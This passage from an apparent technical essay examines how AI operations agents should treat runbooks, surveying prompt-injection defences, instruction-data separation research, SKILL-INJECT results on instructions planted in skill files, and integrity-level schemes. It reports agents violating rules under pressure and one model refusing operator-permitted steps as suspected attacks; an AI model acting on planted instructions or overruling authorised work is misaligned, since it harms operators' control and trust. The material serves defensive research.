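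Tests of this kind mostly check whether the database ends up correct. *SOPBench* (2025) had already pointed out that this can miss whether the agent followed the procedure. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored outcome and process separately on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated industries. In one task, a bank customer disputes a payment by phone. If the bank wants the dispute confirmed in writing, US rules require it to tell her so and give her the address to write to. An agent can file the dispute correctly without telling her either. Across seven models, 69.3% of runs reached the right outcome, but only 13.8% also followed the required process.

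A language model did much of the grading for *CXBench*, and it alone flagged 329 of the 466 runs that had the right outcome but a faulty process. Yu and colleagues had an expert check 120 runs, and the expert agreed with 95% of the process failures the model had flagged. They had used the same runs to refine the grader, so the 95% is somewhat inflated. Even so, grading errors are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

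Pressure seems to widen the gap between completing a task and following the rules. In *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026), GPT-5 completed 98.2% of tasks under combined pressures but complied with the rules in 35.2%, and appeals to authority were the most reliable trigger for violations. An outage brings urgency, and often a senior manager who wants it resolved quickly. *MANTRA* (2026) reports a simpler fault in weaker models, which tended to call a tool that changes something before any tool that reads information. In the shop, that would mean restarting the pool before counting the connections.

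All these benchmarks treat the procedure as correct. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that τ-bench makes the policy authoritative by construction, so any departure counts as an error. An agent would pass such a test if it failed over to the lagging standby because DB-17 recommended doing so. The scores measure how closely an agent follows sound procedures, not whether it can recognise an unsound one.

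In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) measured how well GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied with response policy on 200 real incidents from a financial institution's security team. The models planned a response to each incident from a menu of five actions, and a verifier written in ordinary code checked each plan against typed rules. A mandatory rule requires a certain action when the incident fits a pattern. An ordering rule requires one action before another, such as collecting forensic evidence before restoring a machine. An approval rule bars an action unless the incident record shows approval.

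The verifier also repairs the problems it finds. If a plan consists only of restoring a machine, the verifier first adds evidence collection, then deletes the restore step if nobody has approved it.

Each model wrote plans with and without the rules in its prompt. With the rules, the share of plans that broke a rule fell from 54% to 47% for GPT-5.2 but rose from 36% to 87% for Claude. Perhaps naming the restricted actions made Claude more likely to propose them. Across the experiment, the verifier removed 466 unapproved actions, 431 of which were restores.

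The analysts' own responses to the same incidents broke no rules, but this is a weak comparison because Barbieri and colleagues had no approval logs for the analysts' actions. They assumed approval when they translated the analysts' tasks into the five menu items. No plan or incident triggered any rules except those on approval. The models were also only proposing actions to an analyst, who could still have asked for approval. The experiment does show that the same policy text can have opposite effects on two models, which makes a prompt a poor place for a rule that must be followed.

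### Which steps should bind

Safety researchers have long had this argument about human workers. In a 2013 review, *Working to rule, or working safely?*, Andrew Hale and David Borys contrast two models of safety rules. In the first, experts set rules in advance as fixed limits on what workers may do, and managers try to suppress violations. In the second, workers develop local, changing rules from experience, and competence is largely the ability to adapt them to circumstances. The shop's head of operations has the first model in mind, while Suchman's canoeist, who plans a route and then relies on skill, fits the second. Hale and Borys draw on both to propose a way of managing rules that centres on monitoring and revising them.

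A single runbook can contain limits and support for judgement side by side, so a team has to sort it line by line. The earlier figures suggest how. Let *p* be the chance that the agent is right when it objects to a step, *F* the harm of following a bad step, and *D* the harm of departing from a good one. Departing pays only if

*pF* > (1 − *p*)*D*

With 18 correct objections out of 67, *p* is about 0.27, and *F* must be more than 2.7 times *D*.

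An agent should almost always follow steps that the law requires. Giving a bank customer an unnecessary notice takes only a sentence, while omitting a required one breaks the law. The agent also can't detect the omission by checking the filed dispute, which looks the same either way. For a related reason, an agent should obey a change freeze, which is a period, such as the week of a big sale, when an organisation forbids changes to its systems. Everyone who wants an exception thinks their own change is safe, and an agent working on one fault can't see what the other teams have planned.

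An agent should follow the steps in order when one step destroys something another needs. Restoring a hacked machine can erase traces of the attack, so the evidence has to be collected first. Similarly, in DB-17, restarting the pool before step 1 would clear the stuck connections that the count in that step would have revealed.

Destructive steps should also be binding, as limits on what an agent may do. The agent may purge the retry queue in step 4 only under the conditions its principals have set and with their approval, and it may not substitute a different deletion it prefers. Reaching step 4 doesn't oblige it to purge the queue, and if a condition fails, it should stop and ask. The same limits should apply to the failover in step 3, since the orders it loses may be unrecoverable.

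Diagnostic hints and usual fixes should stay advisory. A bad hint leads only to a few unnecessary reads. STCLab's note that a system has no central logs is phrased as a prohibition, but if someone later installs central logging, the agent should be free to use it. Similarly, an agent that is allowed to apply a usual fix, such as restarting the pool, doesn't have to apply it.

The five-minute wait is harder to judge because DB-17 doesn't explain it. It could protect against something serious or be one engineer's habit. At ten orders a minute and an 8% failure rate, about four orders would fail during the wait. That loss is small enough that the agent should respect the limit until someone finds out what it is for.

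### Moving binding steps out of the page

A team that wants to make a step mandatory has to require it somewhere other than the retrieved runbook. This is also safer, because if a legal duty appears only in one runbook and the search returns another, the agent may break the law without having read the rule.

One place to put a rule is the operator's standing instructions, where it comes from a principal and is in the agent's context for every task. But the agent can still fail to follow it, as Claude did with the policy text in *SOCpilot*, and every rule takes up context in unrelated tasks.

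Rules can also be enforced in code, with a policy check that refuses an action whatever the model proposes. Yu and colleagues built such a check into their benchmark. The agent can only draft a submission, and the software submits it once the customer has confirmed it and the key fields match. They scored 120 recorded runs of GPT-5.4 with this arrangement and with the agent submitting for itself. The share that passed on both outcome and process was 20.8% when the software submitted and 0.8% when the agent did. Most of that gap came from the checks on submission itself. When they excluded those checks, the agent's pass rate was 18.3%, and the remaining difference could be chance. The code secured the submission step but did little for the rest of the procedure, including the notices that agents omitted.

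Sorted this way, DB-17 might come apart as follows:

| Part of DB-17 | What stays on the page | What moves into instructions or code |
|---|---|---|
| Count the connections | The whole step, with a note on what a bad number looks like | Nothing |
| Restart the pool | The fix and the symptoms it suits | The restart tool saves a connection count before it acts |
| Fail over after five minutes | The reasons to consider it | Human approval, and a refusal if the standby's lag is above a limit |
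| Purge the retry queue | The reasons to consider it | Human approval, and a saved copy of the queue |

Someone has to write these rules and keep them correct. For *CXBench*, the researchers extracted 55 obligations from regulations and merged them into 53 rule cards, each with its source, the behaviour it requires and the evidence that would show compliance. Three senior engineers reviewed every card. Yu and colleagues add that the cards will need new versions as regulations and procedures change. Business software has a longer history of automation by formal rules, and Nandi and colleagues call the manual work behind it brittle and labour-intensive.

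A rule in code can also go out of date, and an agent can't reason its way around it as it could with an outdated instruction in a runbook. If the shop set the limit on lag at five seconds and later moved to a standby that normally runs ten seconds behind, the check would refuse every failover, including one the shop badly needed. Each check therefore needs an owner and a way for an authorised person to override it. If nobody will agree to maintain the limit on lag, the shop could drop it and keep the requirement for human approval, which has no threshold to go out of date, though the approver would then have to look at the lag herself.

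## Separating advice from instructions inside the model

Once the shop has moved DB-17's binding steps into instructions and code, the page still contains a connection count, a pool restart and some reasons to consider a failover. The model has to treat these differently from the operator's own orders. Developers have several methods for this, but they designed most of them to stop prompt injection, so the methods are meant to make the model treat retrieved text as data, which it can summarise, search or quote but never carry out. That suits an assistant that reads email but may not suit an agent whose documents are full of steps that somebody wants it to take.

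### Labels and ranks

The easiest method is to label the retrieved text. Software puts a tag before and after each passage, and the operator uses the system prompt to instruct the model not to follow any instructions between the tags. Spotlighting, a family of techniques from 2024, marks outside text with special delimiters or re-encodes it so that it looks different from the operator's text. But if the tags are ordinary characters, anyone who can edit DB-17 can type them too.

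Instruction hierarchy training changes the model instead of the prompt. Developers rank the sources of text, with the system prompt near the top and retrieved data at the bottom. They then fine-tune the model, training it further on chosen examples, to follow the higher-ranked source when two conflict. OpenAI's chain of command ranks text similarly.

To measure how well such methods work, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) defined a separation score in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* They add a short extra task, called a probe, to either the instructions or the data, and compare the outputs. The model should answer the probe when it is in the instructions and ignore it when it is in the data. In one test, the model judges the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the output contains "murder", the model has answered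 the probe, since that word is unlikely to appear in an assessment of the launch.

Let *N* be the number of probes the model answers when they are among the instructions, and *B* the number of those it also answers when they are in the data. Then

separation = (*N* − *B*) / *N*

Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 probes when they are presented as instructions, and also answers 40 of those 160 when they are presented as data. Its separation score is (160 − 40) / 160, or 0.75. Its utility score is the share of all probes that it answers as instructions, here 160 / 200, or 0.8. Utility matters because a model could score well on separation while answering very few probes.

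Zverev and colleagues tested nine models from 2023 and 2024 on 9,160 items. With the instructions in the system prompt and the data in the user's message, separation ranged from 13.3% to 73.2%. More capable models did no better. GPT-4 scored 20.8% and GPT-3.5 scored 56.6%, perhaps because a stronger model can easily do both the task in the instructions and the one in the data. Adding tags and an order to ignore instructions in the data raised GPT-4's score to 95.3%, although GPT-4 had helped to write the test. The same changes raised Llama-3's score only from 30.8% to 49.8% and did not raise Gemma-7B's.

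Fine-tuning worked better on this score. It raised the average for the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but their average utility, which measures obedience to legitimate instructions, fell from 67.8% to 50.0%. Llama-2's utility fell from 83.3% to 16.5%. A model like the fine-tuned Llama-2 would rarely act on a stray line in DB-17, but it would also rarely do what the shop's operator asked.

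### Separation in the embeddings

A language model starts by converting each token into a vector, its embedding. In an ordinary model the word "restart" gets the same vector whether it comes from the operator or from a runbook, and the later layers have to work out the difference from context. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, changed this first step. Their software rotates the vector of every data token by 90 degrees, taking the coordinates in pairs:

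(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₄, …) → (−*x*₂, *x*₁, −*x*₄, *x*₃, …)

The rotation adds no parameters. The software that assembles the prompt chooses which tokens to rotate, so an attacker can't prevent the rotation by writing text in a document. In a system that retrieves documents, the user's request counts as instructions and every retrieved document counts as data.

The researchers built this into six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on ordinary examples without attacks. Separation was 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than in the same models with only tags and a prompt. In Qwen3 8B, for instance, it rose from 45.3% to 71.4%. The average success rate of planted instructions fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark, but only from 45% to 36% on another. When Zverev and colleagues gave the planted text the unrotated vectors, the model followed it almost twice as often,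 which is good evidence that the rotation itself causes the improvement. However, all the tests had a single turn, whereas an agent reads a page, acts and reads again.

LLMON, a markup language from IBM, does not change the model's architecture. It uses six reserved tokens to mark off every instruction and every piece of data as a named block (Hind, Ahmed and colleagues, *LLMON*, 2026). An execution block then names the instruction to carry out and the data to use. The context can hold several instructions, but the model should carry out only the one named in the execution block.

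They also tried the notation without training. Software read the block boundaries and hid the unselected blocks from the model's attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones. On a test of 100 items with competing instructions, this raised the average score of three models from about 42% to about 71%. Hiding DB-17 this way would make its bad step harmless, but it would also defeat the purpose of retrieving the page.

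Shbita, Hind and colleagues (2026) report the newest results in *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*. They trained two Granite models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on 4.4 million examples in the notation and then with reinforcement learning. On a benchmark that plants instructions in an agent's tool results, where DB-17 would arrive, attack success fell from 99.2% to 5.6% for the smaller model and from 52.8% to 3.1% for the larger. On a benchmark that plants them in ordinary text, attack success fell to 0.1% or less for both. The larger model lost 1.4 points of general ability, most visibly in mathematics.

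These models' training included 130,000 examples in which the correct output ignored a planted instruction. A final stage used about 1,000 pairs of responses to injected tool results. The figures therefore measure the combined effect of the markup and extensive training to ignore planted instructions. The shop needs to know what else a model trained this way ignores.

### Why runbooks are a poor fit

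There is a short argument that these methods suit runbooks badly:

1. The methods teach a model not to carry out instructions it finds in data.
2. The useful content of a runbook is instructions.
3. So the model either ignores useful steps or has to tell good instructions from bad ones by some other means.

Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about skills in *SKILL-INJECT*. A skill file consists entirely of instructions, so a defence that looks for instructions among data cannot identify any bad ones.

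The point about training is true, but it is unclear how broadly it applies. A question about crows has nothing to do with the user's task, and a model that learns to leave it unanswered may have learned only that data can't set a new task. If a user asks how to reset a router and the retrieved manual contains six imperative sentences, the model should repeat them, and doing so breaks no rule about data. The LLMON training set includes about 35,000 examples that teach the model to base its answers on retrieved documents. Similarly, the on-call engineer has set the task by asking the agent to fix the checkout, and DB-17 only supplies ways to do it.

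Obeying a page looks more like acting on its advice than like quoting it. If the agent restarts the pool because the page recommends a restart and the count supports it, the tool call looks the same as one made in blind obedience. Training that discourages actions suggested by data could easily suppress both kinds of restart. The preference pairs in the LLMON training come from this kind of situation, where a tool result contains an injected instruction and the agent has to choose what to do next. A low attack rate doesn't show whether the model would still restart the pool when that would help.

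Runbook pages vary in how much of their value lies in their instructions. DB-17 contains only four imperatives. GitLab's template also calls for explanations, and STCLab's note about missing logs was a statement of fact. A model that refused every instruction in its data could still use facts like these.

One reply to the argument is to rewrite the steps as descriptions. Before DB-17 reaches the model, software could change step 3 to "The page proposes a failover if errors last five more minutes." The operator would then instruct the agent to consider what pages propose. The new sentence doesn't look like an order, and it shows that the step comes from a page, not the operator. If training has made the model less likely to follow imperatives in data, this wording may let it use the step.

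But rewriting doesn't separate good steps from bad. If someone had added a step that sent the customer table to an outside address, the software would turn that into a proposal too. The earlier example of a page that calls purging the queue "the usual fix" has the same problem. Rewriting also needs a model, which could drop the five-minute condition or follow an injected instruction itself. So rewriting can preserve useful steps, but the agent must still judge each proposal on other grounds, such as the live state and the operator's permissions.

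That is acceptable, because anyone who takes advice has to judge it. It also means that separation covers only part of the definition of advisory text. A model that reliably separates instructions from data would meet the condition that a page can't grant permissions, but it would still need some way to decide whether the failover is a good idea.

Developers could add a third category for advice. Zverev and colleagues mention that further rotations could represent more than two levels, but leave this to future work. LLMON allows any tag, so a block could be marked "advice". An operator can also name a block from DB-17 as the instruction to carry out, which would amount to the engineer's order to "follow DB-17". But a model has to learn what a tag or rotation means through training. To teach "advice", the training examples would have to include the same step both where the model should take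 it and where it shouldn't.

### The same step, permitted and forbidden

SKILL-INJECT has this structure, although it is used for testing, not training. Schmotz and colleagues added instructions to 23 skill files on subjects such as office documents, machine learning, payments and healthcare. Thirty of the added instructions are obviously harmful, such as deleting all of the user's files. Whether another 41 are harmful depends on context. For example, an instruction added to a skill for making presentations is to copy each edited file to a backup server, which could be good practice or theft depending on who owns the server.

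The researchers tested each context-dependent addition with a policy that permits the action, with one that forbids it, and with no policy. The policies went in the system prompt or the nearest equivalent. The agents ran in isolated containers, and a language model then examined their output, files and command logs to decide whether they had done the user's task and the added one.

The paper's text gives 126 cases that pair a context-dependent addition with a user task, but a chart caption gives 139. The detailed percentages fit only 139. Opus 4.5's lowest rate is 1.4%, which is 2 cases in 139, and no whole number of cases in 126 rounds to that. The results for harmful additions likewise fit 82 cases, not the 76 in the text. In the text, Haiku 4.5's rate of carrying out context-dependent additions with no policy is 41.0%, but in the detailed results it is 8.6%. The table below gives the detailed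 results as the percentage of cases in which the agent carried out the addition, with the last column calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Harmful additions | Context-dependent, no policy | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted minus forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | not given | 64.7 | 68.3 | 47.5 | 20.8 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3 | 57.6 | 74.8 | 45.3 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7 | 59.7 | 53.2 | 25.9 | 27.3 |
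| GPT-5.2 | 18.3 | 30.2 | 21.6 | 6.5 | 15.1 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3 | 32.4 | 30.9 | 24.5 | 6.4 |
| Opus 4.5 | 15.9 | 26.6 | 1.4 | 7.2 | −5.8 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 12.2 | 2.9 | 9.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | not given | 37.4 | 58.3 | 41.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not given | 36.7 | 57.6 | 33.1 | 24.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2 | 67.6 | 85.6 | 56.8 | 28.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7 | 46.0 | 68.3 | 42.4 | 25.9 |

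These models date from 2025, so the pattern of results is more useful than the exact rates. A ban in the operator's own instructions often failed to stop the action. Gemini 3 Flash carried out more than half of the forbidden additions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash carried out slightly more additions with the ban than with no policy. In the printed example, though, the permitting policy approves backups to the central server, while the forbidding one bans transfers to "unapproved destinations" without stating whether this server is one, so some agents may have wrongly concluded that the ban didn't apply.

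The strangest results came from Opus 4.5, which carried out 26.6% of the additions with no policy and 1.4% when the operator had permitted them. In the reasoning that Schmotz and colleagues print, the model treated the permission as part of an attack. They tried several other ways of presenting the permission, but none reliably helped. An operator who authorises a runbook step could therefore make such an agent less likely to carry it out.

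Using a second model to screen the files had a similar weakness. Screening models recommended between 88% and 99% of the clean skills, and between 4% and 35% of those with additions. When a policy permitted the added action, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 still recommended none of the files, while both Gemini models recommended 63%. A shop that screened its runbooks this way might reject pages its operator had approved.

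Where the added instruction appeared also mattered. Agents carried out 53.8% of context-dependent additions written out in the file, but 71.8% of those that pointed to a script, often because they ran the script without reading it. In a test of three models under the ban, adding a sentence to the skill's short description raised the average rate from 26.1% to 43.7%. That description sits in the system prompt, so an agent that uses such descriptions to find its runbooks already has some of their text among its operator's instructions.

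### Authorised minus forbidden

The usual headline for a test like this is the attack rate, the share of forbidden or harmful actions that the agent carries out. For a runbook agent that is half of what matters. The paired policies make it easy to include the other half with what may be called the authorised-minus-forbidden measure, a name and a combination proposed here and not in the paper:

gap = *P*(carries out the step | authorised) − *P*(carries out the step | forbidden)

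Three invented agents show why the attack rate can mislead.

| Invented agent | Authorised | Forbidden | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its runbooks | 3% | 2% | 1 point |
| Obeys its runbooks | 96% | 94% | 2 points |
| Checks what its operator allows | 88% | 9% | 79 points |

If a team judged the three agents only by attack rate, it would choose the one that ignores its runbooks and get almost nothing from them. Schmotz and colleagues report that GPT-4, for example, had the lowest attack rate of all the models they tested, largely because many of the skill files were too long for it. It missed both the added instructions and the legitimate ones, and completed the fewest tasks. Among the models in the detailed results, Haiku 4.5 had the lowest attack rate for forbidden additions and also completed the fewest user tasks.

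The gap can also mislead. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini has the largest one in the results, at 29.5 points, yet it carried out 45.3% of the forbidden additions, so nobody should give it access to a production database because of its gap. The measure gives equal weight to skipping a permitted step and taking a forbidden one, but a failover that loses 400 orders is far worse than a restart that has to wait for an engineer. A team should therefore report both rates next to the gap. SKILL-INJECT also has too few cases to measure small gaps reliably. Sonnet 4.5's 6.4-point gap comes from 43 cases against 34, which could be chance.

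The measure is also hard to apply to advice. In the benchmark's backup example, the policy that permits backups also tells the agent to make one after every change, so the agent should comply. But when the operator only allows a runbook step, the agent should still decline it if the system is in the wrong state for it. If the shop tested its agent on an authorised failover to the lagging standby, a good agent would refuse, and the measure would count the refusal against it.

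The shop should instead test a step that the incident calls for, such as restarting the pool when every connection is stuck, and change only the operator's policy between runs. The counterfactual test described earlier changes the standby's lag. An agent that treats DB-17 as advice should pass both tests.

### The inseparability argument

All the methods above reduce errors without eliminating them. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) argues that some errors are unavoidable in a large class of models. It compares prompt injection to the buffer overflow, an old kind of attack in which a computer runs data as code because it stores both in the same memory.

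Their argument is about a property they call Semantic-Faithful Control. A model has this property if its decisions, such as whether to refuse a request or authorise a tool call, may depend on what untrusted text means but never on how it is encoded. A plain English sentence and an encoded version of it must therefore lead to the same decision.

The proof has three parts. It begins with the problem of recovering where a piece of text came from, given only the model's internal representation of it. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

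½ (1 − *TV*)

where *TV*, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations are. It is 0 when they have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap. At 0.9 the best possible classifier would be wrong 5% of the time. The next part points out that if a model gives any attention to untrusted tokens while it is deciding on a tool call, those tokens enter the calculation. Finally, there are infinitely many ways to encode one meaning, and training covers a finite number of them, so training can't certify that the model treats them all alike.

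The argument assumes that all text passes through the same representations, that nothing in the architecture enforces the distinction between trusted and untrusted text, and that the system's decisions result from this shared process. These assumptions fit most current language models. The argument also claims that the internal representations of trusted and untrusted text overlap. This is easy to prove for the initial embeddings, since "restart" has the same vector whoever writes it, but Pant and colleagues assume it for the later layers, which have processed the context.

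The ASIDE measurements are relevant to that assumption. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and rotated embeddings, a simple classifier separated instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy at the first layer. A finite test can't prove that the two distributions never overlap, but the error in recovering the source must have been small. Yet the same model followed planted instructions in 41% to 47% of cases on the benchmark where ASIDE helped least. A model can therefore represent the source of a text almost perfectly and still act on the text. This weakens the first part of the proof as an explanation of prompt injection and supports the point about untrusted tokens entering the decision.

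Pant and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which researchers found meaningless strings that turned refusals into compliance across several models. This shows that encoding can change a real model's decision, but not how often a page from an organisation's own runbook store would do so.

The theorem also supports less than its title suggests. A model may have a property even if nobody can certify that it does. The result doesn't quantify the failures, so it is compatible with an attack rate of 50% or of one in a billion, and Pant and colleagues expressly accept that some defences work better than others. A model that refused every request would satisfy Semantic-Faithful Control, since its decisions would never vary. The theorem doesn't apply where something outside the model authorises tool calls, as the shop's approval check does for the failover.

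Semantic-Faithful Control would not have helped with DB-17's actual fault either. The failover step is in plain English and means exactly what its author intended. An agent that carried it out however it was encoded would satisfy Semantic-Faithful Control and still lose 40 minutes of orders.

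## Deciding how much to trust a document

A model that perfectly separated instructions from data would still have to decide how much to rely on runbook DB-17. It can't decide this from the text alone, because the text doesn't show who has edited the page or how the system has changed since the page was written. Software has to record those facts separately, where the agent can read them.

### Relevance, provenance, freshness and authority

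Relevance is how closely a text matches the query. Provenance is the record of who wrote, changed and approved it, and where they stored it. Freshness is how recently someone checked it against the system it describes. Authority is whether the agent must follow the text, which is the case only if a principal has put it in force.

These properties vary independently. Suppose that during the checkout incident, somebody without a login comments on the ticket: "Standby caught up this morning, safe to fail over." The agent might then have three texts to consider.

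| Text | Relevance | Provenance | Freshness | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DB-17 | High | A known engineer, on the shop's wiki | Checked 14 months ago | None of its own |
| The policy on production changes | Low | The head of operations | Reviewed last year | Binding |
| The ticket comment | High | Unknown | Ten minutes old, perhaps never checked | None |

A similarity search would rank DB-17 and the comment near the top and might miss the policy, which doesn't mention checkouts or connection pools. The score measures only relevance. Tencent's assistant compensates by searching validated procedures first, but Shen and colleagues index each procedure by its problem description. The search doesn't compare the query with the root cause and steps stored with it, so a procedure with the right symptoms and the wrong fix would match as well as a correct one.

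Freshness needs more than a date stamp. If someone corrects a typo in DB-17 today, the wiki will show today's date, although nobody has looked at the failover step for 14 months. The store should therefore record the last check separately from the last edit. Even the date of the last check means little by itself, because a page checked last week is out of date if the migration happened yesterday. A more useful label compares two dates for each step:

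needs rechecking if *t*(checked) < *t*(changed)

Here *t*(checked) is when someone last checked the step, and *t*(changed) is when the part of the system it acts on last changed. In DB-17, the migration would trigger a flag on the failover but not on the connection count. The label takes extra work because someone has to record which part of the system each step acts on.

### Three grades

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) sorts operational documents into three grades. Authoritative documents include policies written as code, signed configuration baselines and the register of systems and their owners. Advisory documents include runbooks, tickets and postmortems. Chat logs, documents from outside the organisation and log text that users can influence are untrusted. An agent may use untrusted text to form hypotheses, but must not take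 a write action based on it without independent checks. The paper grades measurements as "mixed" because they can be incomplete or misleading.

The scheme rates freshness separately from these grades, so a runbook can become stale and still be graded advisory. The search software should record each text's source, period of validity and grade, and whether newer evidence exists. When the agent is considering a write action, the search should favour recent and authoritative sources. DB-17 would be graded advisory and marked stale, and a record of newer evidence could have pointed the agent to the migration.

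Bilal and colleagues arrived at the scheme by reviewing 185 sources, and they don't report an experiment on whether agents act better when they can see the grades. The shop would also need to refine two of the grades before using them. "Authoritative" covers both policies, which bind the agent until their owners withdraw them, and configuration baselines, which describe the system and may be wrong if they are old. The shop should also grade each passage of a ticket by its author, because a single ticket can contain both a manager's approval and an anonymous comment.

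*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Raouf, 2026) describes an assistant that sorts alerts for a security team and can start predefined response playbooks. The paper lists "approved playbook definitions" among the assistant's trusted inputs, along with detection rules and commands from authenticated analysts. It classes ticket comments from users as untrusted or only partly trusted.

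Allahbakhsh and colleagues trust the playbooks because they assume the attacker is an outsider who can plant text in web pages, log entries, email headers and ticket comments but cannot access the playbook definitions. They ask whether an attacker could have written the text, while Bilal and colleagues also ask whether text written in good faith might have become wrong. For example, DB-17's failover step would lose orders even though no attacker has touched it.

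The shop could reasonably call its runbooks "trusted" if a named person approved every version, few people could edit them, and someone rechecked them after each relevant change. The case would be stronger if the procedures could do little damage on their own, as with the security assistant, which needs human approval for destructive actions. A wiki that many people edit and nobody regularly checks is better graded "advisory". Even on a well-kept wiki, "trusted" should mean only that the organisation wrote the page and stands by it, so the agent would still need permission for the failover.

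### The lowest-source rule

An agent that has graded individual documents still needs a way to grade a proposal that draws on several of them. Kenneth Biba set out a rule for this in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force. Earlier work on military computers had concentrated on who could read secrets. Biba wanted to control who could change information and to stop bad information from indirectly corrupting good information.

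His model assigns an integrity level to each subject, which is an active program, and each object, such as a file. Under his strict policy, a subject may read only objects at its own level or above, and may change only objects at its own level or below. A trusted program therefore never reads untrusted data, and an agent under this policy could not open the shop's ticket.

Biba's "low-water mark" policy allows the subject to read anything, but lowers its level to match what it reads. Write *L*(*x*) for the level of *x*. When agent *a* reads document *d*, its new level is

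min(*L*(*a*), *L*(*d*))

The agent may still change only objects at its current level or below. The rule for proposals follows in three steps:

1. After reading documents *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, the agent's level is the minimum of its starting level and *L*(*d*₁), …, *L*(*d*ₙ).
2. A proposal *p* is an object that the agent writes, so *L*(*p*) can't exceed the agent's level at that moment.
3. Therefore *L*(*p*) ≤ *L*(*d*ᵢ) for every document *d*ᵢ that the agent has read.

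A proposal is thus no more trustworthy than the least trusted source behind it. Biba proved the same for chains of programs, so passing the proposal through a second agent doesn't make it more trustworthy. Similarly, if a proposal is sound only when the page and the comment are both right, and the page has a 90% chance of being right and the comment a 50% chance, the proposal has at most a 50% chance of being sound.

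Designs for AI agents have adopted the rule. *APPA* (2026) gives combined data the lower of the two trust levels and lets a tool require a minimum level before it runs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents a basic version with two levels, trusted and untrusted. Two levels are too few for runbooks, because DB-17 would have to be either trusted enough to direct a failover or as untrusted as a stranger's comment.

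In the shop's example, the agent reads one source of each grade: its operator's instructions (authoritative), DB-17 (advisory) and the ticket comment (untrusted). It proposes a failover because DB-17 recommends one and the comment says the standby has caught up.

*L*(proposal) ≤ min(authoritative, advisory, untrusted) = untrusted

The agent can't take a write action based on the proposal without an independent check, so it reads the standby's lag and finds it is still 40 minutes.

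The comment supports the proposal but lowers its grade, because the safety of the failover now depends on a stranger's claim that the standby is current. DB-17 gives no reason to think it is. With DB-17 alone, the proposal would have been advisory.

If the comment had only repeated the advice to restart the pool, a proposal to restart it wouldn't have depended on the comment. The low-water mark would still lower the grade, because it is based on everything the agent has read. Software can't easily be more precise. *Kairos* (2026), a design for enforcing security rules on agents from outside the model, describes tracking individual values through a language model's inference as an open problem.

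### When everything sinks to the lowest grade

One objection is that almost every incident begins with a ticket or an alert containing someone else's text. The agent would drop to "untrusted" within a few steps and stay there, so approvers would see the same grade on every proposal and learn nothing from it.

Biba raised this objection himself, writing that the low-water mark policy has "rather disagreeable behavior" because a program can shut itself out of files it needs to change and can recover only by restarting. He also considered a variant in which a file's level drops when a lower-level program changes it, but careless use could reduce every program and file to the lowest level in the system. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) finds the same difficulty in agents that work through a computer's screen. Treating the whole screen as untrusted would preserve integrity but make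 the agent useless. The paper's remedy is to label regions of the screen separately, much as the shop could label passages of a ticket.

The MITRE report also contains a version that blocks nothing but gives each object a "corruption level", the lowest level of any information that could have influenced it. In the shop, a request to approve the failover could include the line "lowest source: anonymous ticket comment". This line takes little effort to add and is useful if the approver reads it.

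Independent checks can raise the level of trust in a document. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes a way to do this for agents that save notes between sessions. Information from an untrusted source can support a consequential action only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the relevant value, or if a user freshly approves that exact action. An internal registry and a confirmation from a bank would count as two sources, but two copies of one web page would not. The user's approval works once, for a particular tool, value and amount, so nobody can reuse it for a different payment.

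For the failover, the agent needs to confirm the standby's lag. It could compare the last transaction on each database and also consult the monitoring system. Two readings from one monitor wouldn't be independent, since a stalled monitor would get both wrong. If the sources agreed that the lag was zero, the proposal would deserve a higher grade. The comment would be no more reliable than before, but the proposal would no longer depend on it, because the measurements would support the failover just as well without it.

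Louck compared this mechanism with existing kinds of defence on eight models. The attacks disguised where a note came from, for instance by having the agent restate a web page in its own words. They succeeded up to 68% of the time against the existing defences and never against Louck's. That result largely follows from the design, because the mechanism relies on a label of origin that the attacker in the test cannot forge. Louck acknowledges that the guarantee fails if the labels are wrong.

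The labels also don't suit runbooks well. Louck's four origins are users, trusted tools, the agent itself and untrusted outside content. Text from a trusted tool may drive actions. DB-17 reaches the agent through the shop's own search tool, so if the shop listed that tool as trusted, a stale page could justify a failover. The shop would need a fifth origin for colleagues' advice, which could inform a decision without authorising it.

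### Who can edit the page

A label on a page is only as reliable as the control over who can change the page. This too follows from Biba's model. A subject may change only objects at its own level or below, so if *W* is the set of people and programs that can edit page *d*,

*L*(*d*) ≤ *L*(*w*) for every *w* in *W*

Suppose that 300 employees can edit the shop's wiki, and so can a script that copies text from customers' tickets into it. DB-17 then belongs in the same grade as customers' tickets, even with an "approved" banner at the top. The grade is based on what could happen to the page, though most pages on such a wiki may be honest. A page in this grade can be trusted enough for deciding which connections to count, but not for a failover.

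The set *W* is usually larger than the list of editors, because it includes anyone who can add names to that list. The MITRE report concludes that when users can change an access list themselves, the list alone supports no firm statement about the integrity of the contents. Anyone who can edit the "last checked" field also matters, because they can make an outdated page look current.

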